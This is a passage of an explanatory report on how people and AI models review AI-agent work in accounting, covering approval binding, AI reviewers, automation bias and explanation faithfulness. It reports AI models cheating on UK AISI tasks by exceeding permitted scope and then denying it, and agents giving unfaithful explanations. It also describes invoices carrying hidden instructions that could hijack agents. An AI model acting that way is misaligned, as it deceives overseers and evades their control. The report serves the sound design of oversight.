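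4. If the two match, the payment goes out and the approval expires, so nobody can use it again. If they differ, the payment goes back for a new approval.

The software in step 3 has to be outside the agent's control. An agent that checks its own payments could skip the check by mistake, or because an attacker has tricked it.

Gong and colleagues built a prototype that works this way and compared it with two simpler designs. They ran 36 simulated attacks, such as changing the recipient after approval, using an expired authorisation or sending the same payment twice. A design that let the agent pay directly accepted all 36. A design that ran checks in the agent's coordinating software, but did not bind the approval to the payment, accepted 20. The prototype accepted none, and all three designs accepted the eight legitimate payments.

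These results are limited evidence for the design, because the tests used fixed scenarios and no live AI model, and a required check that works correctly will always stop the attacks it was built to stop. Gong and colleagues say the results do not show how well the design would work in production. The 20 attacks that got past the simpler checks are probably more useful, because they show how much can go wrong between a sound check and the final payment.

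GitHub applies a simple form of binding. If someone adds new code after Copilot or a person approves a pull request, the approval lapses.

Binding each review more strictly to the work reviewed can mean that agents solve fewer tasks. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maker-checker system for coding agents in which a reviewer receives the exact version that the preparer finished and cannot edit it. Before any step counts, the system must confirm that the task, version, report and review all belong together. On a set of software repair tasks with a 30-minute limit, an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20, while agents using the full system solved 7 of 19 and completed the final sign-off in none of the 19 runs.

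Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but stopped early after seeing interim results, so they treat the experiment as exploratory. They think the design could do better if ordinary software handled the record-keeping and the model did only the coding. Checking a payment's fingerprint takes a fraction of a second and needs no model, so an accounts department should not expect losses on that scale. But staff will be tempted to bypass a system that rejects legitimate items too often.

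Binding an approval to an item does not make the approval correct. At Citibank, three people approved a transfer that differed from the one they intended. A fingerprint of the transfer would still have matched, because no one changed the transfer after the approval. The approver's screen must also show the details that the fingerprint covers, in a form she can understand.

### Whether the machine counts as one pair of eyes

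Read literally, a four-eyes control requires two people, so an agent and one approver do not satisfy it. A company that replaces the clerk with an agent and keeps the same approver has gone from two people to one, even though its process chart still shows two steps.

Some would argue that this is too strict. The agent does read the invoice, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired clerk, and may catch a wrong total or a duplicate. If the control is meant to catch honest mistakes, it seems reasonable to give the agent's check some weight, as long as the company has measured how often the agent is right and the approver checks the entry against separate evidence.

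Counting the agent as one of the two parties is much harder to justify if the purpose is to prevent fraud, because a dishonest approver does not need a second person to collude. The company should therefore still require two people to sign payments large enough to need two signatures, whatever the agent does beforehand.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to verify certain biometric matches separately before anyone acts on them. For example, an AI system might propose that a face on camera belongs to a particular person. The people are verifying that proposal, so it cannot also count as one of the verifications.

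Under the same approach, two people would separately check the agent's entry for the licence invoice against the contract. That would be excessive for $18,000, and probably for most of the other 12,000 invoices. A wrong match can lead the authorities to the wrong person, but the company can reverse a wrong accounting entry next month. Two separate checks might still be justified for a change to a supplier's bank details or a very large payment.

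Anthropic's seats work differently because the author fills one of them. This makes sense if the author has written the change or read it closely, but less sense if an agent wrote it and the author only asked for it. With two seats, the colleague in the second could then be the only person who has read the code. An accounts department has the same problem if it counts the person who instructed the agent as one of the two people its four-eyes rule requires, unless that person also examines the result.

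### An AI model as the reviewer

A company could also have another AI model review the work. Human review of 12,000 invoices a month, at three minutes each, takes 600 hours, or about four full-time employees. A model could check all of them without fatigue, probably at much lower cost. It could also open every attachment, including those that busy approvers skip, so fewer errors would be hidden from the reviewer.

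Software vendors already use AI to review work that AI prepares. By default, Copilot's review tool checks the code that GitHub's Copilot agent writes before the agent finishes a pull request. GitHub's medium-effort reviews use three models and a fourth that combines their findings. Emett and colleagues suggest that comparing independent models can reveal inconsistency, bias and drift.

The benefit depends on how often the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it codes all 12,000 invoices without seeing the agent's entries, and the company sends every disagreement to a person. Each model gets 240 invoices (2%) wrong. The table assumes that when both are wrong about an invoice, they give the same wrong answer.

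| Share of the agent's errors that the second model repeats | Wrong entries on which the models agree | Disagreements sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the errors are unrelated) | 5 | 470 |
| 25% | 60 | 360 |
| 50% | 120 | 240 |
| 90% | 216 | 48 |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the company could not find out which row it is in by testing each model separately. In the last row, the models disagree on only 48 invoices a month, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that both are excellent.

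To find out, the company would have to run both models on invoices whose correct treatment it already knows and count the mistakes they share. The agent would make only about ten errors on 500 invoices, which is too few to learn much from, but about 100 on 5,000. If the second model repeated 50 of those 100, the true share of the agent's errors that it repeats would probably be between 40% and 60%.

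The preparing and reviewing models are likely to make some of the same errors, partly because both read the same badly worded invoice and outdated coding guide. KPMG warns that when agents share one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas a team of people would bring different perspectives, but it does not measure the effect. Using another vendor's model may help, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

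A model that judges finished work may also be biased. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found that models used as judges favour longer answers, are influenced by the order of the answers, and tend to prefer their own. A reviewing model might therefore give too much weight to an agent's long, confident explanation. The company can reduce this risk by making the check independent, as in the example above, and giving the second model the invoice and the contract but not the agent's entry or its reasons.

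The LoopSkill experiment provides a little direct evidence about AI reviewers. Besides the full system, Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version that added a separate AI reviewer to the coding agent. This version solved 11 of 19 tasks, compared with 14 of 20 for the coding agent alone. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be chance, and the review had to fit within the same 30-minute limit. Still, the result is a reason to measure what an AI reviewer adds before using it in place of a person in the control.

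An attacker can also target both models at once. Gong and colleagues cite research in which text from an untrusted source took control of AI agents during realistic tasks. For example, a fraudulent invoice might contain a line in tiny white type saying that the finance director has already approved it. A person would not see the line, but both models might treat it as true.

### A second model or a fixed rule

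For some errors, a fixed rule is a better check than a second model. A common rule is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. If a company orders 40 chairs at $250 each, receives 38 and gets an invoice for 40, the rule finds a $500 difference and holds the invoice. It does this every time, even if the invoice contains instructions to an AI model hidden in white text.

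The rule has no view on anything outside those three documents. The table compares it with a second model on five kinds of error.

| Error | Three-way match | Second AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier bills for 40 chairs and delivers 38 | Catches it if the delivery record is right | Likely to catch it if it sees the delivery record |
| The agent reads $1,900 as $9,100 | Catches it if the order shows the right price | May catch it, unless a poor scan misleads both models |
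| A sham supplier sends a bill for work that nobody ordered | Holds it if the company requires an order | May find the bill plausible |
| The agent charges a full year's licence to this year | Misses it, because the amounts agree | May catch it if it reads the contract dates |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | Unaffected | May follow them |

Fixed rules work best on quantities, prices and totals. A second model is more useful where someone has to interpret a document, as with the licence.

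A fixed rule is also only as independent as its data. If the agent reads the invoice, types the quantity into the system and records the delivery, the rule may be comparing the agent's own entries with each other. The delivery record should come from the warehouse, and the order from the person who placed it. Companies should also check what a vendor means by "three-way match". KPMG describes an agent that can perform one by reading documents in several formats and following written business rules. That match relies on a model's interpretation of the documents, so its results can vary in ways that a fixed rule's cannot.

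The company could combine the two kinds of check by running the fixed rules first, having a second model examine the contracts and service periods, and sending a person every item that fails a rule or on which the models disagree. It would still have to decide who configures the second model. If the analyst who wrote the agent's instructions also writes the second model's, he will probably give both the same wrong rule about annual licences, and the models will agree on every one.

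## What happens to review as the volume of AI-prepared work grows

A fixed rule or a second AI model can check any number of invoices, but human reviewers have limited working hours. An agent that prepares 12,000 invoices a month could probably prepare 60,000 without much delay, and the company might not hire anyone to review the extra 48,000. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they consider in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

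### Thirty-six seconds per invoice

If the volume rises from 12,000 to 60,000 invoices a month and the company keeps the same 600 hours of review, the time for each invoice falls from three minutes to 36 seconds. In that time a reviewer could compare the supplier and the amount with the original invoice, but could not open a contract, find the start date and work out the prepaid portion.

Suppose the agent improves at the same time, so that its error rate halves from 2% to 1%. Before the growth, it made 240 errors a month, and reviewers who caught 80% of them missed 48. Now it makes 600. If the hurried reviewers catch only 30%, they miss 420. The share of invoices still wrong after review rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, even though the agent has become twice as accurate. (This leaves out errors that no reviewer could see, which would raise both totals.)

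The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate at 60,000 invoices | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of invoices still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 552 | 48 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 480 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 360 | 240 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 180 | 420 | 0.7% |

To keep the number of missed errors at 48, the reviewers would have to catch 92% of errors, a higher rate than they managed when they had five times as long for each invoice. A company that has grown fivefold can probably tolerate more wrong invoices in total, so a fairer target is to keep the share of wrong invoices at 0.4%, which requires catching 60% of errors.

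Even in the bottom row, the reviewers find 180 errors in 600 hours, compared with 192 before, so a manager who counts corrections would see almost no change.

These detection rates are assumptions. No published study seems to measure how well people review AI-prepared invoices at this speed, so any evidence for a fall as large as 80% to 30% has to come from other kinds of work.

Less time does not always do that much damage. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes radiologists who read the same kind of scans with and without AI support. With AI, their average time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13, their sensitivity (detection rate) fell by 7%, and they raised fewer false alarms. But the radiologists lost 38% of their time, whereas the invoice reviewers would lose 80%. Cancers were also far more common in the study's scans than in ordinary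 screening, which probably made them easier to catch.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in the laboratory in 2005, and many later experiments have replicated it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

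The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, spreading them over nine months to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in one session and missed a much smaller share. The gap can't be due to the scans' difficulty, though the radiologists may also have tried harder in a special session.

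How often each type of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

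An accounts department could have the same problem. If a tenth of the agent's 600 errors are costs charged to the wrong year, reviewers see one such error in every 1,000 invoices, or 0.1%, which is below the game's 0.15% threshold. They could therefore miss many of these errors just because they are rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible causes of the effect: searchers may give up sooner, need stronger evidence before they call something a target, or stop looking in the places where the rare target would be. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had skipped has removed the effect. Studies conflict on whether adding a second searcher helps. Mixing in known targets helps, at least if they closely resemble the real ones.

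Most of this research uses images, and finding a letter T among Ls tests attention more than knowledge. To catch the $18,000 licence, a reviewer has to understand prepaid costs and do a calculation. The effect appears among radiologists, baggage screeners and drivers, so it probably occurs among accountants too, but we can't tell from these experiments how large it would be for invoices.

### Why a better agent may get less scrutiny

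Reviewers also respond to how good they think the machine is. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, using predictive algorithms that predate today's agents. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at math to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real test result.

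He randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect AI, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Those with the 85% AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

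Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can either accept the machine's view for free or pay a cost to find the right answer. As the machine becomes more accurate, it leaves the recruiter in doubt less often, so paying the cost is worthwhile less often. The same reasoning applies to invoices. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the reviewer's detection rate, *L* is the average loss from an uncorrected error and *k* is the cost of a careful check, the check pays for itself when:

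*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $3, the average error costs the company $250, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors. Checking an invoice then saves an average of $4 if the error rate is 2%, but only $2, less than the check costs, if the rate is 1%. A reviewer who starts skimming when the agent improves may therefore be making a sensible decision about the average invoice. But that average includes both phone bills and $2 million service contracts, and a reviewer who gets used to skimming the phone bills can start skimming the contracts too.

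The experiment is limited as evidence about accounts departments because an AI that is wrong 15% of the time is much worse than the agent in this example, and the recruiters were freelancers hired for an hour. Collins (2024) also asks, in the subtitle of *Human-AI collaboration*, whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, and overriding good advice can make the result worse. But a company that counts the reviewer as a control is claiming that the reviewer catches some of the agent's errors, which a reviewer who always agrees cannot do.

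A study of radiologists shows that a wrong suggestion can strongly sway people who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

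| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The detection rate in the top row is about as low as the 30% assumed for hurried invoice reviewers, even though the radiologists were not under the same time pressure. However, they were choosing between several grades for ambiguous images, where a suggestion can easily sway the decision. A reviewer checking a contract with a printed start date has a clearer basis for disagreeing.

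### When approving becomes routine

Coding agents provide the most direct recent evidence about people who approve an AI's actions one after another. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

A 97% approval rate could be right if 97% of the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

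About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. An invoice reviewer with 36 seconds per item would reach 50 items in half an hour. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. Many of them may never have read the requests carefully.

Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check. The testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas someone who approves payments could lose their job over one. The experiment also put a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, so it cannot separate the effects of routine and rarity. In an accounts department, routine and rarity would usually occur together anyway.

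Users reject Claude's proposals much more often when the proposal is a whole plan, turning down 39% of plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan, but they do show that users of the same product can give a proposal careful thought when the decision merits it.

Many users eventually stop approving an AI's actions one by one. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run almost any command without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them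 had apparently moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. An invoice approver usually can't make that switch, because the agent has already finished the entry when the approver first sees it.

### A warning with 711 lines

Companies sometimes add warnings to guard against inattention. A trading error at Citigroup's London broker-dealer in May 2022 shows the risk of adding too many. No AI agent was involved, and the trader was approving their own order rather than a colleague's.

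The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the value in a field that normally shows the size of the order. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure.

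A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at one second per line would have taken about 12 minutes. The trader overrode most of them at once, without having to scroll down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. These blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A last window showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. These orders started to reach the trading algorithm within about 40 seconds of the first warning.

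Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed an unexpected position in a separate risk system and cancelled the order. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The trader had the true total on the screen, unlike the approvers of Citibank's Revlon transfer.

The people monitoring the trades did no better. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

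The regulators put most of the emphasis on a missing limit. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, and the same block in London would have stopped the whole order. The case therefore doesn't prove that a shorter list of messages would have been enough to stop it, but it does show how a long list can hide the most important fact. The trader had to work out from hundreds of messages about individual shares that the order was more than 7,000 times too large.

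An invoice agent could easily flag every small mismatch, such as a supplier's abbreviated name. A flag on a changed bank account would then look like all the others.

### Evidence that people resist AI or use it well

Auditors do not always defer to machines. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 senior audit staff considered a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. They all received the same evidence that the allowance was too low. Some learned that the evidence came from their firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups received the same description of the source's reliability.

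Auditors who received the advice from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the bank's estimate, but only when the bank had used a well-structured method. When the bank's method depended more obviously on judgement, the source of the advice made no such difference. The tendency to discount advice because a machine produced it is known as algorithm aversion.

*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two later experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill discounted good AI-supported advice heavily, while those who had written about their strongest skill discounted it less. The researchers think that pressure to learn about AI makes some auditors feel inadequate, and that these auditors protect themselves by dismissing its output.

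These findings are evidence against the idea that people automatically trust AI. But in both cases the advice was good and the auditors were wrong to discount it. In the first experiment, the AI was also used to challenge someone else's figure, which is closer to the reviewer's role than the preparer's. An accountant with the same bias might scrutinise an agent's entries closely and then ignore its warning about a duplicate invoice.

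*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* provides better evidence of useful disagreement. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and the radiologists were right on 76 of them. This shows that experts can overrule a machine for good reasons. The count doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the occasions when most of the radiologists accepted a wrong answer.

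The most relevant study for accountants, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They moved about 8.5% of their time, or nearly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as talking to clients and quality assurance. AI use was also associated with more detailed ledgers and a monthly close 7.5 days faster.

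The time an agent saves can go into review, but how much each client benefits depends on how the number of clients changes. Suppose an accountant used to spend eight hours a week on review and adds all 3.4 saved hours to it. Total review time rises by 43%, but with 55% more clients, each client gets about 8% less review time.

The results have limits. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that almost all the surveyed accountants used the software of the company working with the researchers. Firms also chose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms may have adopted it sooner, which is why Choi and Xie planned a controlled experiment. A more detailed ledger can still contain wrong entries, and a faster close might mean less checking.

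### Which effect is likely to win

Distrust is probably strongest when the agent is new, because reviewers have no track record to judge it by, some resent the change, and its first mistakes are memorable. At this stage, the main drawback of review may be the time spent on entries that were correct.

If the agent then goes for months without an obvious mistake, reviewers will probably trust it more and check its work less carefully. The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users fits this pattern, although it may partly reflect that people who like the product are more likely to keep using it. A company that tests its reviewers during a three-month pilot may therefore record a higher detection rate than they will sustain.

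Review time matters most when it falls below what the necessary steps take. If checking a contract takes two minutes, cutting the time per item from six minutes to three might make little difference, but cutting it to 36 seconds makes that check impossible, however motivated the reviewer is. More time will not do much for a reviewer who expects to find nothing, so in a well-staffed department with an excellent agent, the rarity of errors and low reviewer effort are likely to be bigger problems than lack of time.

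Whether the saved time improves review depends on how management uses it. Suppose clerks used to spend five minutes preparing each of the 12,000 invoices, or 1,000 hours a month. If the company moves all those hours to review and keeps its volume steady, each invoice gets eight minutes of review, up from three. If volume grows to 60,000 invoices, each gets 96 seconds. If the company also lays off the clerks, each gets 36 seconds.

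Experienced reviewers can use the AI's confidence scores to decide where to focus their limited attention. Choi and Xie found that experienced accountants intervened more when the scores signalled uncertainty. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the same research, junior staff were more likely to accept output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. But the accountants who use the scores best would give the least attention to an error that leaves the score high, as the one in the licence invoice might.

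### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A clerk who codes invoices by hand will eventually make a mistake on an annual licence, have a manager send it back, and learn to check the start date. If that clerk later becomes an approver, the lesson helps them catch the agent's errors, but someone who has only approved finished entries may never learn it.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that auditors will also lose motivation. They argue that people work best when they have some control over their work, feel competent at it and feel connected to colleagues, and that moving from preparing to reviewing could weaken all three. They expect the loss to carry over into later tasks that don't involve AI. They propose to test this by having some auditors complete a loan-loss task themselves while others prompt an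 AI to do it, then measuring both groups' motivation and judgement. The paper is a proposal and reports no results.

The evidence on whether experience improves review is indirect and somewhat mixed. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and in Westbrook's trial only the experienced nurses did better in pairs. But in Dell'Acqua's experiment, it was the experienced recruiters who did worse with the better AI. Experience seems to help people recognise an error when they are checking for one, but experienced people may still not check.

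None of these studies followed accountants over several years to see whether they lost skills after they stopped preparing entries. MIT Sloan's account of Choi and Xie's research lists as an open question how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. A company that tests its approvers this year might find no loss of skill, because most of them learned the work before the company started using the agent.

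## What a reviewer can check when the machine's reasoning cannot be reproduced

Even a skilled approver has to choose how to check the entry for the $18,000 software licence. She could run the agent again to see whether it proposes the same entry, read its explanation, or open the contract and work out the charge herself. These checks test different things, though discussions of "explainable" AI often treat them as one. An agent can give the same wrong answer every time, or a right answer with a false explanation.

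### Whether the agent gives the same answer twice

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same invoice should in theory produce the same entry every time.

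In practice, the same prompt often doesn't produce the same answer, because the scores the model gives to possible next words can change slightly. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If "prepaid" and "expense" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that word may differ too.

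Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified batch size as the main cause of the variation. The lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. It then removed the variation by redesigning the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them.

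Khatchadourian and Franco also measured how much outputs varied on financial tasks. Five models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote database queries and summarised information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the results at temperature zero.

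| Model | Questions about filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The settings matter a lot. Raising the temperature to just 0.2 cut Qwen's figure for questions about filings from 100% to 56%.

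Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that regulated financial work should use small models, because large ones vary too much. The evidence for this is thin. Only one of the five models had more than 100 billion parameters, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the vendor ran that model. The Thinking Machines result also suggests that engineering can make a large model repeatable. And the standard is strict, since two explanations that differ by a comma count as different even if both charge $4,500 to this year. (Both researchers work at IBM, which makes the Granite model.)

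A reviewer probably cares more about whether the agent is right every time than whether its wording is identical. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks, which included reconciliations and accruals, and nine models attempted each task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1, the best model on one measure, got 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once. No model got more than 2.6% fully right all eight times.

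These low figures partly reflect strict marking. To pass, an answer had to meet every criterion for its task, about 14 on average. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Newer models probably do better. *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Mercor's public leaderboard for the benchmark, lists a top score of 71.5%. That score comes from a set of 100 tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. Mercor still finds that the best models complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try.

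Rerunning an agent can reveal errors. If it charges an $18,000 licence to this year in one run and spreads the cost in the next, at least one of the entries is wrong, and a person should check the invoice. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that an entry is right, because an agent whose instructions misstate the policy on prepaid costs may charge the full $18,000 to this year every time. If 150 of 240 errors in a month repeat in this way, running the agent three times on every invoice could expose at most the other 90.

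Rerunning also can't replace saved records of what the agent did last March, since the model may have changed.

### Whether the explanation shows where the answer came from

Agents usually give reasons for their entries. For the licence, the agent might write that it read the contract, found the dates and applied the company's policy. The model generated that text in the same way as the entry. The text may describe what led to the entry, or only give a plausible account of how someone could have reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

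A reviewer can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a single fact. Suppose someone adds a note to the invoice saying that the company expensed last year's licence in full on payment. If the agent's entry changes from $4,500 to $18,000 whenever the note is present, the note is affecting the entry. If the explanation still cites only the accounting policy, it has left out the reason for the change.

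Asking the agent directly may not help. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they could do. It did not prompt any of them to cheat, and it counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or took an explicitly prohibited action. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

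UK AISI found the cheating by having another AI model read each model's full record of reasoning and actions. That monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its results as minimum estimates. We also can't tell from this method how much the written reasoning would have revealed without the record of actions. Still, the approach gives reviewers a reason to look at what the agent did before asking the agent about it.

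In accounting, a reviewer can also check whether the documents an agent cites support its entry. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements from invented businesses and asked for journal entries with the supporting documents listed. In a detailed test of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. The list had to match exactly, so one missing document made it wrong. Stronger citation instructions lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points.

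This shows that a correct entry can come with a wrong list of evidence, though it doesn't show which documents the model actually used. An approver who opens only the listed documents may be unable to confirm a correct entry, or may miss the contract that would show an entry is wrong.

Gong and colleagues use fixed rules, not the model's explanation, to decide whether a payment may go ahead. The rules also record a reason code, such as a missing approval or an expired mandate. Only this record counts as the auditable explanation, and separate software can repeat the decision from the saved inputs. This works well for questions that fixed rules can answer. A reviewer could use the record to see why the system released the payment for the licence, but not why the agent treated the whole cost as this year's expense.

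People's accounts of their own reasoning are imperfect too. A clerk who copied last month's entry may believe she applied the policy, and a clerk who is hiding a theft will lie. But a reviewer can ask a clerk about things that are not in the file, such as whom she phoned and what she was unsure about. She remembers doing the work, and she knows the reviewer could phone the same supplier and catch her in a lie. An AI agent questioned the next day usually has only its saved records to go on. It writes a new answer from them and faces no consequences if the answer is false.

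In other ways an agent is easier to examine than a clerk. The software that runs it can log every file it opens and every action it takes. If the agent's explanation cites a contract that the log shows it never opened, the reviewer can reject the explanation without knowing how the model works. The company can also change one fact and have the agent repeat the task with no memory of its first attempt, whereas a clerk would recognise the invoice.

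### How cheaply the answer can be confirmed

A reviewer who can confirm the answer directly can rely much less on the agent's explanation. This is more practical for some tasks than others. The times in the table are rough guesses for a simple case.

| Task | What the reviewer can compare the answer with | Time | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | The order, the delivery record and the invoice | Under a minute | Very little |
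| Bank reconciliation | The bank statement, and later statements for items still open | A few minutes per open item | Whether the explanation for a difference is the true one |
| Lease classification | The lease contract and the tests in the accounting rules | Half an hour | The discount rate, the asset's useful life, and whether the company will renew |
| Impairment estimate | No document settles it | Several hours or days | Most of the inputs |

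For invoice matching, it hardly matters that nobody can reproduce the agent's reasoning. Either 38 chairs arrived or they didn't.

Lease classification is partly a calculation. Under US rules, a company that leases equipment must classify the lease as either a finance lease, which it accounts for much like a purchase, or an operating lease. One test is whether the present value of the payments (what the future payments are worth today at a chosen discount rate) amounts to substantially all of the asset's fair value. Many companies use 90% as the cut-off.

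Suppose the company leases a machine worth $95,000 for five years and pays $20,000 at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 6%, the payments are worth about $84,200 today, or 88.7% of the machine's value, so the lease does not meet this test. At 5%, they are worth about $86,600, or 91.1%, so it is a finance lease. A reviewer can repeat the arithmetic in a spreadsheet within minutes and will probably find no mistake, so it is more useful to check where the agent got its discount rate.

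Agents may be weakest at the work that is hardest to confirm. In APEX-Accounting, all nine models scored lowest on schedules and accruals, though one scored equally low on data entry. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the criteria for schedules and accruals and 59.4% for reconciliations. Benchek and colleagues classified the failures in low-scoring runs by the three best models and found that 59% to 79% of each model's failures were errors of reasoning. Checking that the agent had all the right documents would miss most of those failures.

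Ordinary software can do some of the checking at almost no cost. Tumpati and colleagues asked each model for accounting entries and a final balance sheet, then ran the entries through a simple ledger program and compared the program's balance sheet with the model's. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but the balance sheet it wrote was exactly right only 6.7% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 32 percentage points. The totals, like the arithmetic for the licence, are better left to ordinary software.

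### Forming an expectation before seeing the agent's figure

An impairment estimate is harder because no document contains the answer. Suppose the company bought a smaller business some years ago, and its books now show that business at $45 million. If the business is worth less than that, the company must write off the difference. One simple way to estimate the value is:

*V* = *C*/(*r* − *g*)

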